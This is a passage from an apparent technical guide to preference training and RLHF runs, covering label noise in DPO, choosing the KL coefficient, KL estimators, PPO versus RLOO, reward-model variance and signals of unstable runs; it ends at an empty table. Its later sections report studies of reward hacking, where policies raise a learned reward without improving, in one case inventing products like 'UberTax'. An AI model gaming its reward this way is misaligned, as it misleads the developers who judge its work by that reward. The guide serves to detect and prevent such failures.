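| Sigmoid loss | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Smoothing and the corrected loss both produce a large gradient when the policy gives the labeled preference a very low probability ($p$ = 1%). The last two losses produce almost no gradient there, which helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if it is a rare correct label about something the policy gets wrong. Training starts in the 50% column, where the losses differ only in step size, so they may behave almost alike in a short run.

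Several votes per pair, or a judge's probability, show which labels are doubtful. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) shifts each soft label $q$ against whichever answer the policy currently favors, by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets how cautious the method is. With $\rho = 0.1$, a label of 0.60 drops to 0.45 if the policy already favors that answer, while a label of 0.95 drops only to 0.88. The policy can therefore become confident only where the votes are clear. With one yes-or-no label per pair, the shift is zero and the method is ordinary DPO.

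### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy reaches a scaled gap of 2.2 if the preferred answer gains 11 nats and the rejected one loses 11. It reaches the same gap if the preferred answer loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 27. In the second case, the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely than before, and the probability that both answers lose goes to answers that nobody compared.

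This is most likely when the two answers are similar, because an update that makes one less probable also affects the other. Razin and colleagues, who studied this effect in 2024 as "likelihood displacement", found that training a model to prefer one refusal over another could move probability from refusals to harmful answers. Such pairs are common in some datasets, including MultiPref, where they made up a fifth of the disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues read. Pairs of similar answers are also more likely to be mislabeled, and training on them has less predictable effects even when the labels are right.

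Training can lower the probability of preferred answers along with that of rejected ones. A developer can't detect this from the loss curve or from accuracy on held-out pairs, and has to plot the average log-probability of preferred and rejected answers separately. If both are falling, the usual options are to stop training earlier, drop pairs of near-identical answers, or add a loss term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

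### Experiments with injected noise

In 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler warned that a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce a policy's win rate by 30%, according to Xu and colleagues' summary. Later experiments had more varied results. The next table shows win rates for ordinary DPO as researchers flipped more training labels, and for each paper's own method with 40% of labels flipped. Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the pair, while Nishimori and colleagues flipped labels at random.

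| Experiment | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Own method at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu: Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 78.6 |
| Xu: Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Xu: Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Xu: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 | 59.0 |
| Nishimori: Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
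| Nishimori: Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

Results can be reliably compared only within a row, because the judges and opponents differ between rows. Xu and colleagues compared each policy with the supervised model it started from, while Nishimori and colleagues compared each policy with reference answers.

Flipping 10% of the labels ruined the policy in the first row, while flipping 40% lowered the scores of Nishimori's policies by only about 5 points. HH_Golden is unusual because its preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different sources. A model can tell them apart almost perfectly, so DPO can make the gaps between them very wide, and a wrong label then trains the model toward an entirely different kind of answer. Pythia-1B is also small, and Nishimori and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions.

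The second row is a reason to be cautious about win rates. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, the policy's accuracy in picking the better answer fell from 68% to 52%, close to guessing, but its win rate was higher at 40% than at 10%. Either the results vary a lot from run to run, or the judge was rewarding something other than the preferences in the data.

The evidence for smoothing and correction is equally mixed. On HH_Golden with 10% of the labels flipped, smoothing raised DPO's win rate from 34% to 57%, and Chowdhury's corrected loss raised it to 83%. In Nishimori's experiments, neither was clearly better than ordinary DPO at any noise level, even though the researchers gave the corrected loss the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss, which doesn't require the flip rate, beat DPO throughout, even on UltraFeedback with no added noise, where it led by 3 points.

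Xu and colleagues' method kept its accuracy at about 71% on UltraFeedback and 99% on HH_Golden even with 40% of labels flipped. These results are impressive, but the test favored the method because the flips followed a rule it could partly learn. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a logistic model of the pair's features gave a high enough score, and their method corrects flips with another logistic model, which used only the lengths. The method also needed a warm-up period in which only this flip model trained. Without one, the win rate on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped fell from 83% to between 53% and 77%, depending on the training schedule.

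Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and had two judges compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and no preference labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 43.8% of comparisons and the best of three settings of their cautious method won 43.2%. The figures were 36.2% and 35.2% with 30% of labels flipped, and 27.0% and 29.0% with 60% flipped. With a reward model as the judge, the best setting of the cautious method won more often than ordinary DPO with no flips (32.6% against 29.8%) and at 60% (24.1% against 21.8%), but slightly less often at 30% (27.8% against 28.2%). The cautious method did better with both judges only at 60% flips.

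A model also tolerates more label noise when its embeddings of the two sides of a preference are further apart. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or didn't express a given attitude, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up at high flip rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy began to decline steadily at much lower flip rates. The instruction-trained version of the model separated the statements more widely and tolerated more flips. Before choosing a special loss, a team can measure this distance on its own data with the model it plans to train.

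### How far random flips resemble real noise

Random label flips are harsher than real errors in that they reverse easy pairs as often as hard ones. The label on a pair with one safe and one dangerous answer is as likely to be flipped as the label on a pair of good summaries. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm.

More importantly, random flips are too mild because they don't favor any kind of answer, while shared habits do. The flips that Xu and colleagues injected have the same limitation. They depend on length only through the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so a flip is equally likely whether the longer or the shorter answer should win. A preference for longer answers reverses only the pairs in which the shorter answer should win.

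Experiments that add label noise start with data that already contains errors. If 28% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, which is within the range that agreement rates suggest, then randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises the error rate to about 37%, not 48%, because some flips correct wrong labels. A curve that looks flat between 0% and 20% added noise may therefore show the effect of raising the error rate from 28% to 37%.

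A team can run a more realistic test on its own data. It takes the pairs in which the shorter answer won and reverses a third of them, which flips about 16% of all labels if short and long answers win equally often. It then trains one model on these labels and another on labels with 16% random flips, and compares the two on pairs that careful readers have judged. If the models do equally well, a bias toward longer answers does little harm at that level. If the model with the length-based flips does much worse, changing the loss is unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on clearer instructions and new labels.

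## Setting up the reinforcement learning run

After fitting the reward model, the developer has to decide how far the policy may move from the reference model to get higher reward scores. The coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty controls this most directly, so it is the first setting to choose.

### How beta turns scores into behavior

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the second answer one point higher.

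| $\beta$ | Odds of the second answer multiplied by | Its new share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The arithmetic is the same if the extra point is a mistake. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of only 0.22 points raises the rarer answer's share from 10% to 50%, and an error of 0.68 points raises it to 99%. With a small $\beta$, a small scoring error can therefore make the model give that answer almost every time. At $\beta = 0.5$, an error of 0.22 points would raise the share only from 10% to 15%.

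The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value copied from a paper should be used with the same reward scaling. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization work with open Pythia models and didn't rescale the scores in this way. On validation data, their rewards had a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9-billion one. Their $\beta$ of 0.05 was therefore equivalent to about 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.026 for the larger one on a scale with unit variance.

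Real runs often stop well short of the optimal policy, because they can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Huang and colleagues drew a million answers to about 117,000 prompts, or fewer than nine per prompt. An answer with a 1% probability has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among a prompt's samples, although training on other prompts may make the answer more likely.

But a run can also move very far from the reference model. Two of their runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended about 50 and 85 nats away. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for those distances subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, and the policies' scores rose enough to offset it. These policies did better on the combined objective than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The optimizer was working correctly, but the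 penalty was too weak for that reward model.

The right penalty strength also depends on where the reward comes from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that some domains, such as mathematics, did better with a weak penalty or none. A program can check mathematical answers, so the model being trained can move farther from the reference model before high scores become unreliable than it can when a reward model trained on human preferences gives the scores.

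### Letting a controller set beta

To make runs with different random seeds easier to compare, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target distance from the reference model and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL divergence is 9, the policy is 50% over the target. The clip reduces this to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy stays that far over, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 updates. At 512 answers per batch, that is about 18,000 answers, less than 1% of the 2 million in one of their runs. At 6.6 nats, $\beta$ rises by 1% per update. When the divergence is below the target, $\beta$ falls in the same way.

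The controller has two drawbacks. It lowers $\beta$ whenever the KL divergence is below the target, even if moving farther from the reference model would bring no improvement. The target also has to suit the length of the answers, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. In one experiment, the target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same target would allow only 0.008 nats per token.

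According to Lambert, developers who still use the penalty have mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$. Open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, uses 0.05, and TRL, a popular library, has removed its adaptive controller. A controller is still useful for comparing reward models because it keeps the policies trained with them at about the same distance from the reference model.

### Estimating the KL divergence

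Training code uses the tokens the policy samples to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, usually with one of three formulas known as K1, K2 and K3. Let $w$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's.

Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each, while the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats.

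| Estimator | Formula | If the first token is sampled | If the second is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log w$ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| K2 | $(\log w)^2/2$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| K3 | $w - 1 - \log w$ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

The K1 and K3 estimates of KL divergence are both correct on average, but K3 varies less here and is never negative, so it looks like the better choice. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 for InstructGPT and DeepSeek used K3 for DeepSeekMath, the model for which it developed GRPO.

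A good estimate of the distance doesn't guarantee a good gradient for updating the policy, because the gradient also depends on where the code puts the penalty. The true gradient has two parts, since changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy samples that answer. The classic method subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, so training makes answers with a large penalty less likely. This accounts only for the change in sampling frequency. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly, which accounts only for the change in the estimate.

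The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts. Putting the K1 estimator in the reward leaves out one part, but that part averages zero, so the gradient is still correct on average. Putting K1 in the loss keeps only the part that averages zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. The table shows their results next to a worked case in which the policy gives a token a probability of 1% and the reference model gives it 50%. A working penalty should raise the token's logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability. The correct average push is $0.045\beta$.

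| Estimator and placement | Average push on the logit in the worked case | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Up, 0.045 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Down, 0.44 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Up, 0.49 | Stable |

Subtracting K3 from the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction because K3 is always positive. When the policy samples this rare token, K3 is about 45, and subtracting that from the reward makes the token even rarer. K1 is −3.9 for the same token, so subtracting it raises the reward and pushes the policy back toward the reference model. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, using K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried.

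K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Its gradient is that of the token-level KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, rather than from the policy to the reference model. Shah and colleagues found it stable but less effective than K1 in the reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward did better by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions with Qwen, and by 16% and 4% with Llama.

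DeepSeek found K3 in the loss less dependable. When a sampled token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, K3's gradient has no upper limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how these updates accumulate, degrading the policy's answers and destabilizing training. To address this, DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. The ratio starts at 1, so it doesn't change the first estimate, but differentiating it adds the part of each token's gradient that K3 alone leaves out.

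Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to put the penalty when answers are long. Putting it in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it. If an answer of 1,000 tokens drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the first token is penalized for about 10 nats, most of which it may not have caused. Computing the penalty for each token and putting it in the loss avoids this, and Zhang and Ba recommend doing so for reasoning and agent tasks. They also replace the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own past weights. With both changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, up from 50.8% under GRPO.

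Both studies used tasks with checkable answers, and Zhang and Ba base their recommendation partly on the rewards being reliable. Rewards learned from preferences aren't reliable in that way, and the answers in RLHF are often shorter. Putting K1 in the reward is the more cautious choice for RLHF because it penalizes the distance specified in the objective. A moving reference model is riskier because it gradually follows the policy away from the answers the reward model was trained to score.

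### PPO or something simpler

The next choice is the algorithm. The reward model scores only complete answers, but after every token, PPO's value model predicts what the final score will be. A token that raises the prediction gets credit even if a later mistake spoils the answer.

A parameter $\lambda$ sets how much PPO relies on these predictions. Suppose the value model predicts a score of 2.0 before a token and 2.5 after it, but the finished answer scores 1.0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the token's advantage at $\lambda = 0$ is the change in the prediction, +0.5, while at $\lambda = 1$ it is the actual score minus the first prediction, −1.0. Low values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise from later tokens, but they make the advantage more sensitive to the value model's errors.

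Huang and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had done. The copy keeps much of what the reward model learned, which improves the first updates. But reward model training uses only the score at the end of an answer, so the copy's values at earlier tokens have to be corrected during the reinforcement learning run. In one example, the reward model gave a summary a final score of 0.65 but produced values between about −7 and −1.8 at most of the earlier tokens shown.

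Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that RLHF doesn't need a value model. Researchers developed PPO for agents that start from random behavior, where a few unlucky samples can cause destructive updates. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy. In their tests, PPO's reward increased steadily as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, which reduces reliance on the value model's predictions. This suggests that relying on those predictions did more harm than good. PPO's clipping rule affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it didn't hurt performance.

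The alternative is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole answer as one action. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward so far. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's baseline to the average reward of the others. Four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 have advantages of 0.67, −0.13, −0.13 and −0.40.

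Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the human-written summaries, or with the preferred answers in the Anthropic dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
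| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The results show that RLOO works well, but they may make PPO look worse than it is. On the dialogue task with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 60, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong. In Huang and colleagues' replication, which used the same base model and dataset, GPT-3.5 preferred the best PPO policy's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a carefully implemented PPO may do about as well as RLOO.

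RLOO was also less sensitive to noisy rewards than RAFT, which samples several answers and trains only on the highest-scoring one. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the scores, reward fell much more with RAFT than with RLOO at the higher noise levels. RAFT tends to pick answers whose scores were raised by noise, while RLOO learns from all the answers, so some of the errors cancel.

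GRPO uses almost the same comparison as RLOO but then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the KL penalty is in the loss, this division also changes the penalty's strength from prompt to prompt. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation $s$ has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and using a coefficient of $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets an effective coefficient of 0.005, so the penalty is weakest where the reward model's scores differ least. For noisy preference rewards, it is better to subtract the mean and skip the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO does, which makes the method nearly identical to RLOO.

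A value model may be more useful for long answers, where a single final score gives little information about thousands of tokens. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) cites VAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models that reintroduced a value model, with reported improvements in advantage accuracy and stability. For answers of a few hundred tokens, RLOO is easier to start with because it needs one fewer model in memory and has fewer settings to tune.

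### Batch size, learning rate and reuse of samples

The published settings are similar enough to serve as a starting point.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Huang and colleagues, summaries | Shah and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million | 1 to 6.9 billion | 7 and 8 billion |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | REINFORCE with RLOO baseline |
| Learning rate | $7.07\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
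| Batch size | 512 | 512 | 256 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total answers sampled | 2 million | 1 million | – |

A larger batch averages out random errors in the reward model's scores, but halving the noise in an update takes four times as many answers. Increasing the batch size does not remove errors that the reward model makes consistently.

Learning rates in the table fall as the models grow. For each model size, Huang and colleagues used one rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and lowered it steadily to zero during the PPO run. OpenAI had searched for the best rate at each stage. Using a single rate makes the work easier to reproduce, but with these settings the two 1-billion-parameter runs were badly over-optimized, while the larger models did well. A team that changes the model size should run several seeds before relying on settings from another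 project.

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO usually trains on each batch several times. On the first pass, each token's probability is the same as when the policy sampled it. On later passes the policy has changed, and PPO's clipping rule takes effect, usually once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. For example, if a token in a good answer started at 10%, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 12%.

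Four passes is the traditional number, but more can destabilize training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) varied the number of passes in GRPO with Qwen2.5 models. More passes made the reward rise faster at first but also made the updates larger and less stable, and most models collapsed at eight passes or more. Starting with one pass and adding more only if generation is the bottleneck avoids this risk.

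Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, should be disabled. Otherwise the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. The policy then seems to have changed before the first update, and the KL estimate includes noise unrelated to learning.

### Centering the rewards and ending the answer

Huang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. The shift cancels in RLOO and GRPO unless the code also gives some answers a fixed score, as it does for answers that never end.

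The reward model learns to score an answer at a special token that marks its end, so an answer without that token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues handled this in three steps:

1. Sample a fixed number of tokens (53 in their case), even if the end marker comes earlier.
2. Cut the answer at the first end marker and fill the remaining space with padding tokens.
3. Send the result to the reward model, but replace the score with −1 if there is no end marker.

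The fixed score of −1 also discourages answers that run past the limit, but only if finished answers usually score higher. The largest reward model scored two sample summaries from the small supervised model at −3.4 and −4.0. With scores like those, a policy would earn more reward by never finishing an answer. A developer should first check how the starting policy's finished answers score, then set the penalty clearly below those scores.

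Padding can cause a related bug. Many programs also use the end marker as the padding token. Supervised training ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models reliably ended their summaries.

They also tested reward whitening, which here means dividing the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Whitening led to shorter summaries that won less often. But among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without it, so GPT-3.5 may have preferred longer summaries.

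### Reward models that barely separate the answers

A run with sensible settings can still learn very slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. This can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

In the earlier example, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the pull toward the better answer is $0.9 \times 0.1$ times the reward gap. The pull is 0.09 for a gap of 1 and 0.009 for a gap of 0.1. The ranking is the same in both cases, but learning starts ten times more slowly in the second.

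In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this into a general result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across answers the policy samples for the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

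The researchers treated an existing reward model as the truth and used it to label comparisons. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between rewards. They put all the rewards on the same scale, then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO.

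| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one the researchers designed to be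 accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance a hundredfold, but it would also magnify the errors and weaken the KL penalty. Rescaling can't help when the reward model separates terrible answers from decent ones but gives the decent ones similar scores, because the policy writes only decent answers. Training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers helps, as the first row of the table shows. Those pairs are harder to judge, so labelers will make more mistakes.

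High variance isn't enough by itself. Razin and colleagues also tried four publicly available reward models on several policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark, produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest increase in the reward used for training, but the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also varied by policy, so a benchmark ranking isn't enough to choose one.

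A team can check both properties before starting a run. It samples about ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy, scores them with each candidate reward model, and puts the scores on a common scale. It then compares the spread of scores within each prompt and has careful readers judge some pairs of answers. If a reward model's scores show little spread, collecting more comparisons of answers from the current policy is a better remedy than raising the learning rate.

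## Recognizing and repairing an unstable run

A run can fail even with sensible settings, and the failure does less damage if someone notices it early. Training software logs dozens of measurements, but seven of them are enough to detect most faults.

| Signal | Healthy run | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Rises, then levels off | Keeps climbing while other signals drift | Reward gaming |
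| | | Falls suddenly | Oversized updates or a bug |
| KL divergence | Rises slowly and settles | Accelerates | Weak penalty or high learning rate |
| | | Stays near zero | Strong penalty or low learning rate |
| Entropy | Falls gradually | Drops toward zero | The policy repeats one pattern |
| | | Shoots up | The text is losing coherence |
| Answer length | Shifts early, then holds steady | Climbs along with the reward | The reward model or the loss favors length |
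| Gradient size | Stays within a steady range | Repeated spikes | Outlying rewards, or software that disagrees about probabilities |
| Value model's prediction error | Falls early and stays low | Stays as large as the spread of the scores | The value model has learned nothing useful |
| Sampled answers | Improve and stay varied | Stock openings, repetition, odd content | Gaming, drift or a bug, depending on the text |

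Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a probability of 99%. Gradient size is the magnitude of an update before any clipping. The value model's error is meaningful only relative to the variance of the scores. If the variance is 1.0 and the mean squared error is 0.9, the value model explains only 10% of the variance. RLOO and GRPO have no value model, so that row doesn't apply to them.

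von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, gives some rules of thumb for when to investigate. They include a change of more than 30% in average answer length from the starting model, more than 20% of answers reaching the length limit, and PPO clipping more than 30% of tokens. These thresholds come from practice, not experiments, and they have exceptions. RLHF made Nemotron-Cascade's reasoning much shorter while its accuracy on programming problems rose. A clip fraction below 1%, which is also on the list, is normal when the trainer makes only one pass over each batch.

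### Why the reward curve misleads

The reward curve shows whether the optimizer is working, but the reward can rise without the answers improving. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) showed this with ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 didn't find the higher-scoring answers better. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

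Other measurements did reveal the problem. The collapsed policy wrote longer answers with lower perplexity, which means it assigned higher probability to the tokens it wrote. Its KL divergence from the supervised model also changed markedly, and the rewards developed a long tail of unusually high scores. The researchers recommended watching perplexity, length and KL divergence instead of relying on reward and loss.

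They then tested common remedies one at a time. Clipping rewards tightly kept the run steady for a while, but the same warning signs still rose slowly. Only a KL penalty or a term that controls entropy kept training stable for long. They preferred the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, because the entropy term was very sensitive to its settings. Bai and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect, which isn't surprising, since at that setting a KL divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by only 0.1 points.

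The final recipe, PPO-max, combined the KL penalty with moderate reward clipping, limits on gradient size, and a value model that began training before the policy did. It ran stably for 10,000 steps. In the same work, a reward model stopped after 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full epoch, yet gave poor results in PPO, so accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guide to whether a run will be stable.

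### What changes between two checkpoints

A developer with an independent judge can also check whether the two scores move in the same direction. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, did this for policies about the size of GPT-2. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared the answers to each of 64 prompts from successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions.

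| Learned reward | First judge's score | Abahana's name | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one of the two changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

A sixth kind of failure, evaluator gaming, overlaps with the other five. It occurs when the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, which happened in 75 transitions.

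In one case, a policy asked about tax software stopped naming real products and began recommending "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4. Average scores can miss such cases. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking between checkpoints, but the averages never did.

Reward hacking was most common in PPO without a KL penalty, at 37 of 256 transitions (14.5%). Subtracting a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate to about 11%, but the confidence interval for the reduction included zero.

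The 14.5% figure is also hard to interpret. Both scores moved in 120 of those 256 transitions, and the four combinations, in the order of the table, occurred 26, 37, 27 and 30 times. If the two scores had moved independently at random, each combination would have occurred about 30 times. The judge was probably noisy too. Among 512 transitions for DPO and supervised reference models, the two scores never moved together, but one of them moved in 94. Most likely, the judge gave different marks to identical answers. A team that copies this method should score each answer several times and ignore small changes.

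Abahana also trained a classifier to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before the transition, such as length, KL divergence and previous scores. It caught 79% of cases, but only one alarm in six was correct. The test used the same prompts and runs as the training data, so performance on a new run would probably be worse. Such a classifier could still help choose which answers a person reads first.

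### Nemotron-Cascade with a small and a large reward model

NVIDIA's work on Nemotron-Cascade is the most useful public example of an unstable RLHF run and its repair. Wang and colleagues trained one policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, against reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward mostly by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much steadier, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ended about 3 points higher. The two scored 92.0% and 95.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so their scores were a poor guide to how differently training would go.

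Early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model collapsed. The researchers changed how the loss averaged over tokens, then bounded the rewards as well. The next table shows the best checkpoint before collapse from each of three runs, all of which used a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001. ArenaHard is a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult user requests, and its style-controlled version adjusts for features such as length.

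| 7B reward model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B policy | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 47.4 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| Sequence-level loss and bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

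The two changes together extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps, but not every score improved. Bounding the rewards added 400 steps and raised the ArenaHard score by 2 points, while the style-controlled ArenaHard score fell by 0.8 points and the AIME 2025 score by 2.0. The gap between the two ArenaHard scores grew from 2.1 to 5.0 points, so much of the apparent gain from the longer run may have come from style. A developer who cared most about substance or mathematics would have chosen the checkpoint from step 550.

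The next table comes from a different policy, Nemotron-Cascade's own 8-billion-parameter supervised model, trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

| 72B reward model, Nemotron-Cascade 8B policy | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
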